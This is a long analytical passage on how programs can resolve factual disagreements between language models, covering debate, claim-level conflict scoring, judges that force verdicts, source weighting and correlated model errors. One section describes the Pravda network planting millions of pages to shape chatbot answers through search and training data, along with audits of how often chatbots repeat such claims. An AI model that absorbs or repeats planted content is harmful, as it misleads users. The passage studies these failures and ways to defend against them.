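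| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The scores are low partly because the marking is strict and the models are old. But two smaller experiments with Llama show how the number of documents supporting an answer affects accuracy. In one, there were two correct answers, and the researchers raised the number of documents supporting one of them from one to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. In the other, each correct answer had one supporting document, and the researchers added up to three documents with the same false answer. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%.

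Debate did better in both experiments, though its accuracy also fell as the number of false documents increased. Giving each page its own reader protects a correct answer that appears on only one page, but it doesn't protect against copies of a false page, because each copy also gets its own reader.

The false documents were also unusually hard to detect. A fake page on the web might have a suspicious address or no named author, but these documents differed from genuine pages only in the answer. A model could reject them only by relying on its memory, on the other documents or on a detail in the text that no longer fitted the answer.

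### Measuring conflict claim by claim

Many fact-checking scores accept a claim if any page supports it, so they miss the pages that contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim in an answer with each page separately. A model labels the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The claim is in conflict if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the answer:

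CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻) over all claims

where D⁺ is the number of pages that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. If nine pages support a claim and one contradicts it, its ratio is 0.1, while an even split gives 0.5. In the paper's example, four of an answer's six claims are in conflict, so CS-C is 0.67, although every claim has support somewhere and would pass the usual test.

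Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on 2,293 claims, each with a set of pages; 1,280 of the sets contained a conflict. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were genuine (an F1 of 0.94). The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated reference labels. In another 11, a single page contained statements on both sides. Finding a conflict therefore seems much easier than deciding what to do about it.

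In another test, three models wrote short reports on 100 controversial questions, using pages that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were in conflict, whether the prompt didn't mention disagreement, advised caution or gave detailed rules for attributing each view. Part of this may be due to the scoring, which splits sentences into separate claims. A sentence such as "the register gives 212 deaths, but the survey estimates 340" can become two claims that other pages appear to contradict. A splitter should keep "the register gives" with the number, because it is true that the register gives 212 deaths, whatever the survey found.

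Showing a model the conflicts in its answer can help it correct mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, four models answered with ten Google results, were shown which claims conflicted, and answered again. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only told them to consider the evidence carefully.

Counting pages can lead a model to the wrong answer. In one case, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then saw that several official-looking pages said chewing it was also illegal, and changed its answer to match. ConflictScore treats all pages as equally reliable, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. When they had one model rate the pages' trustworthiness first, its accuracy barely changed, from 85.03% to 85.19%.

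### Judges that pick a side

A judge may rarely give a "conflicting evidence" verdict even when the scheme offers one. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how often judges failed to use this verdict on 285 AVeriTeC claims, 150 of which the original annotators had labelled as conflicting. The judges read the annotators' own evidence rather than run a search, so retrieval could not have left out one side.

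One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models voted to refute the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 18.7%. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so more often. The table also shows the results when Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a short, neutral description of the four verdicts.

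| Judge | Picked a side, detailed instructions | Picked a side, neutral wording | Accuracy on one-sided claims, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 79% |

The detailed instructions explained when evidence counts as conflicting, warned the judge against reducing a mixed case to "refuted" and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Most schemes probably have weaker instructions, so the middle column may be closer to ordinary practice. With the neutral wording, however, the share of one-sided claims that the judges wrongly labelled as conflicting was 2 to 15 percentage points lower.

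The judges had often noticed the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked them whether the evidence contained material on both sides and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides on 29 of the 44 claims where it had picked one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. The other two models failed the study's check of whether this question worked on them.

Making the judge list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict helped three of the four models, but it also introduced errors. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. The panel's confidence didn't reveal the errors, since it averaged above 0.85 in 24 of the 28 cases.

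In 13 of 27 cases where the panel picked a side and all three votes were available, two members outvoted a third who had declined to pick one. If the panel returned "conflicting" whenever any member did, it would pick a side on 10% of conflicting claims instead of 18.7%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims would fall from 78% to 67%.

These percentages depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. When two reviewers reassessed 20 claims for Xu, one judged three to be conflicting and the other judged two, but they didn't agree on any. AVeriTeC also uses the conflicting label for claims that are true but misleading, so the percentages don't apply only to contested claims.

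### Why a contested claim shouldn't have a forced winner

Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely and its rival 40%. A judge that always names the more likely answer will be wrong in four out of ten such disputes. Those verdicts will look the same as its verdict on a well-documented fact, such as the date Amundsen reached the South Pole, so a reader won't know which ones to doubt.

The winner may also depend more on the judge than on the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b received the same passages and instructions, but one picked a side on 29% of the conflicting claims and the other on 48%. Replacing the judge could reopen a dispute that the program had reported as settled, or reverse its outcome. By definition, a claim is settled only when evidence rules out the other answers, and a judge's preference for one of two credible surveys doesn't rule out the other.

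Choosing one answer also discards useful information. Someone who reads that the flood killed 340 people can't tell that careful estimates run from 260 to 700. Instead, the program could report that one survey estimates 260 to 420 deaths and the other 500 to 700. It can verify both claims by opening the surveys, even though the true total remains unknown.

Some users need a single number, perhaps for a table or a budget. The program can offer a provisional figure if it explains the choice and lists the alternatives beside it. Someone who knows what the number is for is better placed to make the final choice, because guessing too low and guessing too high may have different consequences.

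### Weighing sources

The strictest way to control quality is to search only an approved list of domains, as JSFactCheckBench does. This keeps out most careless and fake pages, but also small museums, specialist blogs and new websites, which may be the only places that mention Marta Lindqvist. Because the list approves whole websites, it doesn't exclude individual errors, such as a wrong date in a respected newspaper. It can also make a contested claim look settled if it includes only institutions that share one view.

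Blocking known bad domains preserves more coverage, but the list is always out of date. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, covers at least 150 domains and 46 languages. Blocking its existing sites would still remove many bad pages, so The Daily Declaration (2025) goes too far when it argues that the network's size makes this futile. But a story can spread to websites nobody would block. When Perplexity's chatbot repeated the story about Grosu, for example, it cited social media posts.

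Another approach is to prefer primary documents, such as a court judgment, a company's accounts or the original scientific paper. This works well when later pages have copied a fact incorrectly. In the flood example, checking the register shows that the travel website added a zero. However, a primary document is authoritative only for what its writers could know. The register is the best source for the number of certificates, but it can't be used to count the deaths that doctors failed to link to the flood. A government or company may also have a reason to publish a low number. Many facts have no primary document online.

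A program can also search for both a claim and its negation, so that it doesn't collect only supporting pages. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, tested this with five models, four sets of claims and three sources: Wikipedia, Google and the medical database PubMed. Accuracy typically rose by 2% to 10% in relative terms, often only one to four percentage points. With Google results on AVeriTeC claims, for example, Mistral's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell for some combinations, such as Qwen 2.5 with Wikipedia, from 23.8% to 21.4%.

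The negations were sometimes faulty. For the claim that a deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine, a substance in the blood, the system searched for the claim that a surplus decreases it, but both could be true. It also negated "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" as a statement that 95% is not, which repeats the original claim. The formula for merging the two searches keeps only sentences that appear in just one set of results, so it discards any sentence relevant enough to appear in both.

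Combining sources had mixed results. With evidence from all three sources, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose to 57.4%, from 44.4% with Google alone. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it fell from 41.5% to 32.0%. Extra sources can add noise when one source already covers the subject well.

When models disagree, the program can search for each of their answers, so it often doesn't need to invent a negation. Searching for the negation of a fabricated event may find nothing, because journalists don't normally write that a politician didn't make a particular remark until the false story has spread far enough to need correcting.

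### Copies are not extra witnesses

All of these methods can still overrate an answer that appears on many pages. Suppose Lindqvist was born in either 1902 or 1904, both equally likely at first, and each page gives the right year four times in five. One page that gives 1902 makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 80%. If three independent pages give 1902, the odds multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

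so the probability is 64/65, or 98.5%. If two of the pages copied the third, they add no information. They would have given 1902 whether the first page was right or wrong, and the probability stays at 80%.

Often the program won't know whether the pages are copies. Suppose it is equally likely that all three share one origin and that all three are independent. Independent pages would all be right 51.2% of the time and all wrong 0.8% of the time, compared with 80% and 20% for copies. Averaging the two cases gives 65.6% and 10.4%, so the probability that the shared answer is right is 65.6 / (65.6 + 10.4), or about 86%. That is much closer to the probability for one page than for three independent pages, partly because agreement is a sign of copying.

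Copies do the most harm when they outnumber an independent source. If three copies give 1904 and one independent page gives 1902, treating every page as separate evidence produces odds of 16 to 1 for 1904, or 94%. The odds are even if the three copies count as one source, so the dispute stays open.

The program can count origins by following links and citations back to the earliest page, looking for a news agency's name under a story, and comparing the wording. Shared mistakes are especially useful because three writers could find the same correct birthplace separately, but three pages that misspell the Norra Bridge in the same unusual way probably have a common source. Pages that share an origin should count as one source unless their writers did some checking of their own.

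A language model makes copying harder to detect because it can rewrite one story in many ways. The rewritten pages may share no sentences but still depend on the same source. VEX-Bench found that these pages also take fewer resources to write than to check, so a program can't practically investigate every page separately.

### Pages planted for models to find

The Pravda network began in 2022. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that it publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, as The Daily Declaration reports. NewsGuard says the network aims to influence chatbots' answers more than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its pages may reach a chatbot through search or through the training data of later models.

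NewsGuard has published the most regular measurements of how often such efforts succeed. In early 2025, it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims 33% of the time. In a broader audit that August, the chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The rate ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Although Claude had the lowest rate, it was one of the six chatbots that repeated the story about Grosu.

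NewsGuard attributes the increase to a change in how chatbots respond, according to Mezha, so it doesn't necessarily mean that there were more planted pages. In 2024, many chatbots refused to answer questions about the news or replied that their information was out of date. By 2025, more of them searched the web and answered. Searching allows models to settle disputes about recent events, but it also exposes them to pages written to deceive them.

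In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This may be an improvement, but with so few claims, one or two particularly convincing ones could change the result by several percentage points.

NewsGuard's figures don't measure how often ordinary users meet planted pages, because the company chooses claims it knows are false and spreading. The August audit combined neutral questions with ones that assumed the claim was true and prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards. A program that searches for a neutrally worded claim might do better. NewsGuard also sells information about unreliable sources, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need it.

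Cattan and colleagues' results suggest the problem is much rarer in everyday searches. Their annotators found misinformation in the Google results for only 5 of 458 questions, and the researchers think search engines usually rank misleading pages lower or remove them. But the questions covered subjects such as television dates and the origin of peaches, which few propagandists would have reason to target. The annotators could also have missed a false claim that every page repeated.

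Both results can be right. If 1% of 1,000 disputes involved a planted story and the program accepted a third of those stories, it would make three or four such mistakes. The rate could be far higher for a service that mostly checks political news, especially from small countries or in languages with few news outlets.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from deliberate manipulation. When reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, a search may return planted pages because there is nothing better to find. In that case, blocking the Pravda network would leave a gap in the results that another poor source might fill. More reporting on neglected subjects would help against both planted pages and other poor sources, though it would take much longer than adding 150 addresses to a blocklist.

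A website owner may publish machine-written pages only to attract advertising, with no wish to deceive anyone about Marta Lindqvist's birth year. Machine-written pages are hard to count because a page may not show how its text was written. But the program can judge the evidence without identifying the writer. If a machine-written page links to a parish register, the program can follow the link to the register. A page that cites no source should add little to either side of a dispute, whoever wrote it.

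## Errors that models and sources share

A program that searches for evidence only when models disagree will miss errors the models share. Suppose Marta Lindqvist was born in 1904 but both models answer 1902. The program skips the search and gives the user the wrong year. If the models disagree, the program does search, but this helps only if the pages it finds give the right year.

| Models | Sources are right | Sources are wrong |
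|---|---|---|
| Disagree, and one is right | The program searches and can settle on the right answer | The program searches and may settle on the wrong answer |
| Disagree, and all are wrong | The program searches and can find an answer no model gave | The program searches, but an error survives |
| Agree on the right answer | No search, and no need for one | No search, though one would make the right answer look wrong |
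| Agree on a wrong answer | No search, though one would correct the error | No search, and one could confirm the error |

Comparing answers doesn't reveal an error that the models share, and search doesn't correct it if the sources repeat it. If a biographical dictionary misprinted Lindqvist's birth year as 1902 and both models learned it from there, a search would return the dictionary and the judge would mark 1902 as supported.

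The number of errors that escape a search therefore depends on how often models make the same mistake.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. On 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

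More accurate models shared more of their errors. The study's regression for Helm predicts that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation above average, the figure is 74%. One likely reason is that accurate models rarely miss easy questions, so the questions they do miss tend to have an especially plausible wrong option.

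Newer models also make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions without internet access. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This probably isn't comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is based on pairs of models. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

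A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Voting would still help someone who didn't know which model was best, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average model scored only 75%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. But the vote fell well short of the roughly 98% that 15 models of average accuracy would reach if their errors were independent, because these models often missed the same questions.

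A single model can also agree with itself on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who each collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. When at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The model is old and the questions are very hard, so the rate for ordinary facts should be much lower. In a smaller check, GPT models shared confident wrong answers with two of three Claude models more often than expected by chance.

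Models can share an error without having read the same false statement. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether it runs from right to left. The models' accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, compared with about 5 if their errors had been independent.

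Models seem to make some of these errors by guessing from the same pattern. In most older Indian scripts, each consonant letter includes a vowel. The Wancho script, which dates from 2001, doesn't work this way, but all four models answered that it does. Fukui argues that models learn such patterns from the same web text, which contains plenty about famous scripts but very little about obscure ones. Models that know little about a subject may make the same guess based on similar subjects they know better.

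### When the answer key is wrong

Not all of the 172 unanimous errors are clearly mistakes by the models. In 75 of them, the models answered that people use a script for religion, contrary to the answer key. Fukui accepts that another expert could reasonably side with the models on Mongolian and Manchu, because people used both scripts extensively to copy Buddhist texts. The key also lists hiragana, a Japanese script, as having no diacritics, although two small strokes turn the sign for "ka" into "ga". A language model helped code the database that served as the key. Without the religion question, 97 unanimous errors remain, but independent experts would need to recheck them before anyone could treat them all as real.

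When many models give the same answer and it is marked wrong, the error may be in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. They all chose the same option on only one of these, and 36 of the 37 did on six more. For six of these seven questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

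When fewer models agree against the answer key, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key. The study treats these questions only as candidates for correction, because when two of the models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

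A faulty answer key makes shared errors look more common than they are, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two models have 100 joint errors and give identical answers on 60. If 20 of those 60 are faults in the key, the true rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, rather than 60%. But faulty keys don't seem to explain most shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found strongly correlated errors. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

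A program that settles disputes has no answer key, but it can face the same problem when two models agree and a web page contradicts them. The page may be wrong, so the program shouldn't automatically replace the models' answer.

### What disagreement misses in 1,000 claims

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, each with one right answer. Each model is wrong on 200, and both are wrong on 100. They give the same wrong answer on 60 of those 100, the same rate as on Helm.

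| Result | Claims | Do the models disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | No |
| Only model A wrong | 100 | Yes |
| Only model B wrong | 100 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 40 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 60 | No |

The models disagree on 240 claims, which include 140 (70%) of each model's 200 errors. The other 60 errors are among the 760 claims the models agree on, which the program never looks up. About 8% of these agreed claims are wrong, far fewer than the 34% that VeriHarness reports across ten runs of one model on hard office tasks.

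If the search settles all 240 disputes correctly, including the 40 on which neither model is right, the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 94%. A better search engine or judge can't raise it further, because all the remaining errors are on claims the models agree on. If the sources misled the judge on 5% of the disputes, another 12 errors would remain.

If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 claims. If they still gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those claims, they would share 24 wrong answers instead of 60.

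Better models make fewer errors, but comparing their answers may miss a larger share of them. Suppose each model is wrong on only 100 claims, both are wrong on 50, and they give the same wrong answer on 37 of those 50, close to the 74% rate for more accurate models. The number of hidden errors falls from 60 to 37, but disagreement now exposes only 63% of each model's errors.

Adding more models exposes more errors at a higher cost. In the Colombian law study, some models were right and others wrong on 205 of the 305 questions. All 15 were wrong on only five, few of which were simple factual errors. One question required a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed legal doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the right answer. A program that compared all 15 models would have missed very few errors but would have had to run searches for two-thirds of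 the questions. The earlier bill for 1,000 claims came to about $2.31 per disputed claim for searching, judging and human checks. At that rate, 672 disputes per 1,000 claims would cost about $1,550.

### How a false statement reaches both models and search results

Language models learn from web pages, news articles and books, and search engines index many of the same texts. A widely repeated false statement can shape a model's answer, and a search can then return the same statement as evidence for that answer.

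In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a student from New York, added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He wrote that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Eric Randall traced the consequences in The New Yorker in 2014. The name spread to many other websites, the Independent, the Daily Mail, and a book from the University of Chicago Press. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a 2010 Telegraph story as evidence for the name.

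This is *circular sourcing*, in which the press takes a false fact from an encyclopedia that then cites the press as its source. A judge checking the name a few years later would have found an encyclopedia, several newspapers and an academic book that all appeared to support it. Following citations often exposes ordinary copies, but here Wikipedia's citation would have led to the Telegraph, where nothing showed that the name had come from Wikipedia.

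Randall found no online use of the name before Breves's edit, which revealed the hoax. A program can make the same check by using Wikipedia's public edit history to find when a statement first appeared there, then searching for older pages that support it. If it finds none for a supposedly long-established fact, it should treat all the later pages as one source. The check is less useful for recent events and for facts whose older records aren't online.

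Unlike most false claims, a false claim about a nickname can become true through repetition. If enough people call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, that becomes a real nickname, but repeating a wrong birth year for Lindqvist doesn't make it correct.

Correcting an error in an encyclopedia doesn't correct the newspapers or books that copied it, and a model may keep the error until its developer trains a new version. Meanwhile, someone may publish the model's answer on a new page, which search engines can index and later models can learn from. A newer model that learned the correction might disagree with an older one and so prompt a search.

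### Why models that read the same pages aren't independent

Two models with different training can still share an error if they read the same pages. In an extreme test from *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from three companies received only false passages. They agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.96, and were wrong 99% of the time.

Search results are rarely all false, but agreement between models that read the same pages mainly shows that the pages are consistent. Their matching answers add little evidence beyond what one model's answer would provide.

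Letting models search before they answer can therefore hide disputes. From memory, one model might answer that Lindqvist was born in 1902 and another that it was 1904. If both first retrieve the same museum page, which wrongly gives 1902, they may both answer 1902, and the program will treat the year as agreed. Asking the models to answer from memory first would probably preserve more disagreements, though many of them would be false alarms. Giving each model a different search tool may also help, as it did for Tool-MAD's debaters.

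A judge that relies on memory may share the error. Kim and colleagues graded some models using other models' answers as the key. These judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they counted a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. A judge that reads evidence is less likely to do this, but only if the evidence is correct.

### Searching a sample of agreed claims

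A program can estimate how many agreed claims are wrong by searching for evidence on a random sample of them. In the 1,000-claim example, a sample of 100 from the 760 agreed claims would contain about eight errors. Finding eight would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%, or 31 to 114 of the 760 claims. The program could correct the eight errors it found, but about 52 others would remain.

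Even a sample with no errors doesn't prove that the rest are correct. As a rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 100, that is 3%, or about 23 of the 760 claims.

In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked agreed labels in this way. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known software fault, and they examined whether each task's materials referred to the same fault. A language model labelled every task in two separate rounds and gave the same label both times for 1,400. Experts decided the other 107, and in four of those neither of the model's labels was right.

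Reviewers then checked 90 of the 1,400 agreed tasks without seeing the labels, and found two errors. From this, Ding and Wu estimated that there were about 12 errors among the 1,400, or less than 1%, though they don't treat 12 as an upper limit. The estimate is lower than the 31 or so that a simple random sample would suggest because they divided the tasks into groups, sampled some groups more heavily than others, and weighted the results to correct for this.

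A program for settling disputes could sample some kinds of claims more heavily, such as those about obscure people or exact figures. It would then have to weight the results to correct for this, or it would overestimate the number of errors.

Searching for evidence on every agreed claim would be cheap but would produce many false alarms. At 6.5 cents per claim, the combined cost of searching and judging in the earlier bill, all 760 would cost about $50. Suppose the judge rejected 80% of the 60 wrong claims and 5% of the 700 right ones, and the program let a claim stand whenever the judge returned "not enough information". The program would flag 48 wrong claims and 35 right ones, and human checks on all 83 would cost about $620. Searching, judging and human checks would together cost about $14 for each error found.

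Neither a sample nor a full search can catch an error that the sources repeat. The Brazilian aardvark would have counted as a supported claim in a sample, so the estimated error rate is probably too low. VeriHarness's challenger looks for specific ways an agreed answer could be wrong, and it might do better when the error comes from a calculation or a misreading.

### Using models with different training

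Comparing models from different companies does not reliably avoid shared errors. On Helm, having the same developer raised a pair's rate of identical wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In the Colombian law study, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, partly because the two stronger models, Opus and Gemini, shared many right answers.

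*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar results for predictions. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasters can be wrong together because an event was surprising, so these figures may overstate how often models share errors on facts that someone could look up.

A second model is still more useful than a second answer from the same model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors in two answers from the same model were correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the question set. For answers from two different models, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.60.

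It may be possible to choose the second model by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how different two texts, x and y, are with a formula based on file compression:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

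Here C(x) is the size of x after compression, and xy is x and y joined together. If the texts share many patterns, compressing them together saves space and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled versions of the answers to remove the part of the distance that came only from character frequencies.

They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline for chance accounted for each model's error rate and how tempting each question's wrong answers were, so it was stricter than one that assumes random choices. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.216. The pairs that differed most still shared more errors than chance would produce, but the excess was about 48% smaller than for the most similar pairs. Differences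 in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors.

In the 1,000-claim example, both models were wrong on 100 claims, while independent models would both be wrong on 40. If choosing such a pair halved that excess, both models would be wrong on about 70 claims. If they still gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those claims, they would share 42 wrong answers instead of 60. These figures are only a rough guide, because Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing different models makes a group more accurate.

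Comparing two models that were trained differently can expose mistakes that only one of them makes, such as confusing two people or guessing wrong about an obscure subject. It can't expose a false statement that both models learned from their training data, and it may miss a wrong guess that both make when neither learned the facts.

### Primary records and new measurements

When the models and the published pages share an error, you need evidence that doesn't derive from those pages to expose it. For Lindqvist's birth year, that might be the parish register. For the Norra Bridge's length, it could be the original engineering drawings or, if the bridge still stands, a new measurement.

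Ding and Wu's audit shows how a primary record can reveal an error that two other documents share. In 110 of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks, the written description and the code repair matched each other but concerned a different fault from the one in the crash report. In some of the cases Ding and Wu examined, the task's creators had relied on a record that linked the crash to the wrong repair. Comparing the description with the repair would not have revealed the error, but the crash report did because it recorded what happened when the program failed.

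Sometimes no correct record exists until someone makes a new measurement. For about thirty years, textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan reported a count of 46, using better methods. A search of the literature in 1950 would have found almost complete agreement on the wrong number, and a panel of models trained on that literature would probably have repeated it.

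Primary records can be wrong as well. A clerk may have entered the wrong year in the parish register, and every later document may have copied it. Many events left no record, and nobody can now count the crowd at a nineteenth-century funeral. An archive visit or a new measurement also costs far more than a web search, and the program usually can't do either by itself.

A program therefore needs to choose which agreed claims deserve this treatment. Since agreement between the models doesn't reveal which claims are wrong, the choice has to depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For a drug dose, the program could require the officially approved label even when every model and website gives the same number. If the label itself might contain the error, someone would have to check the trial data.
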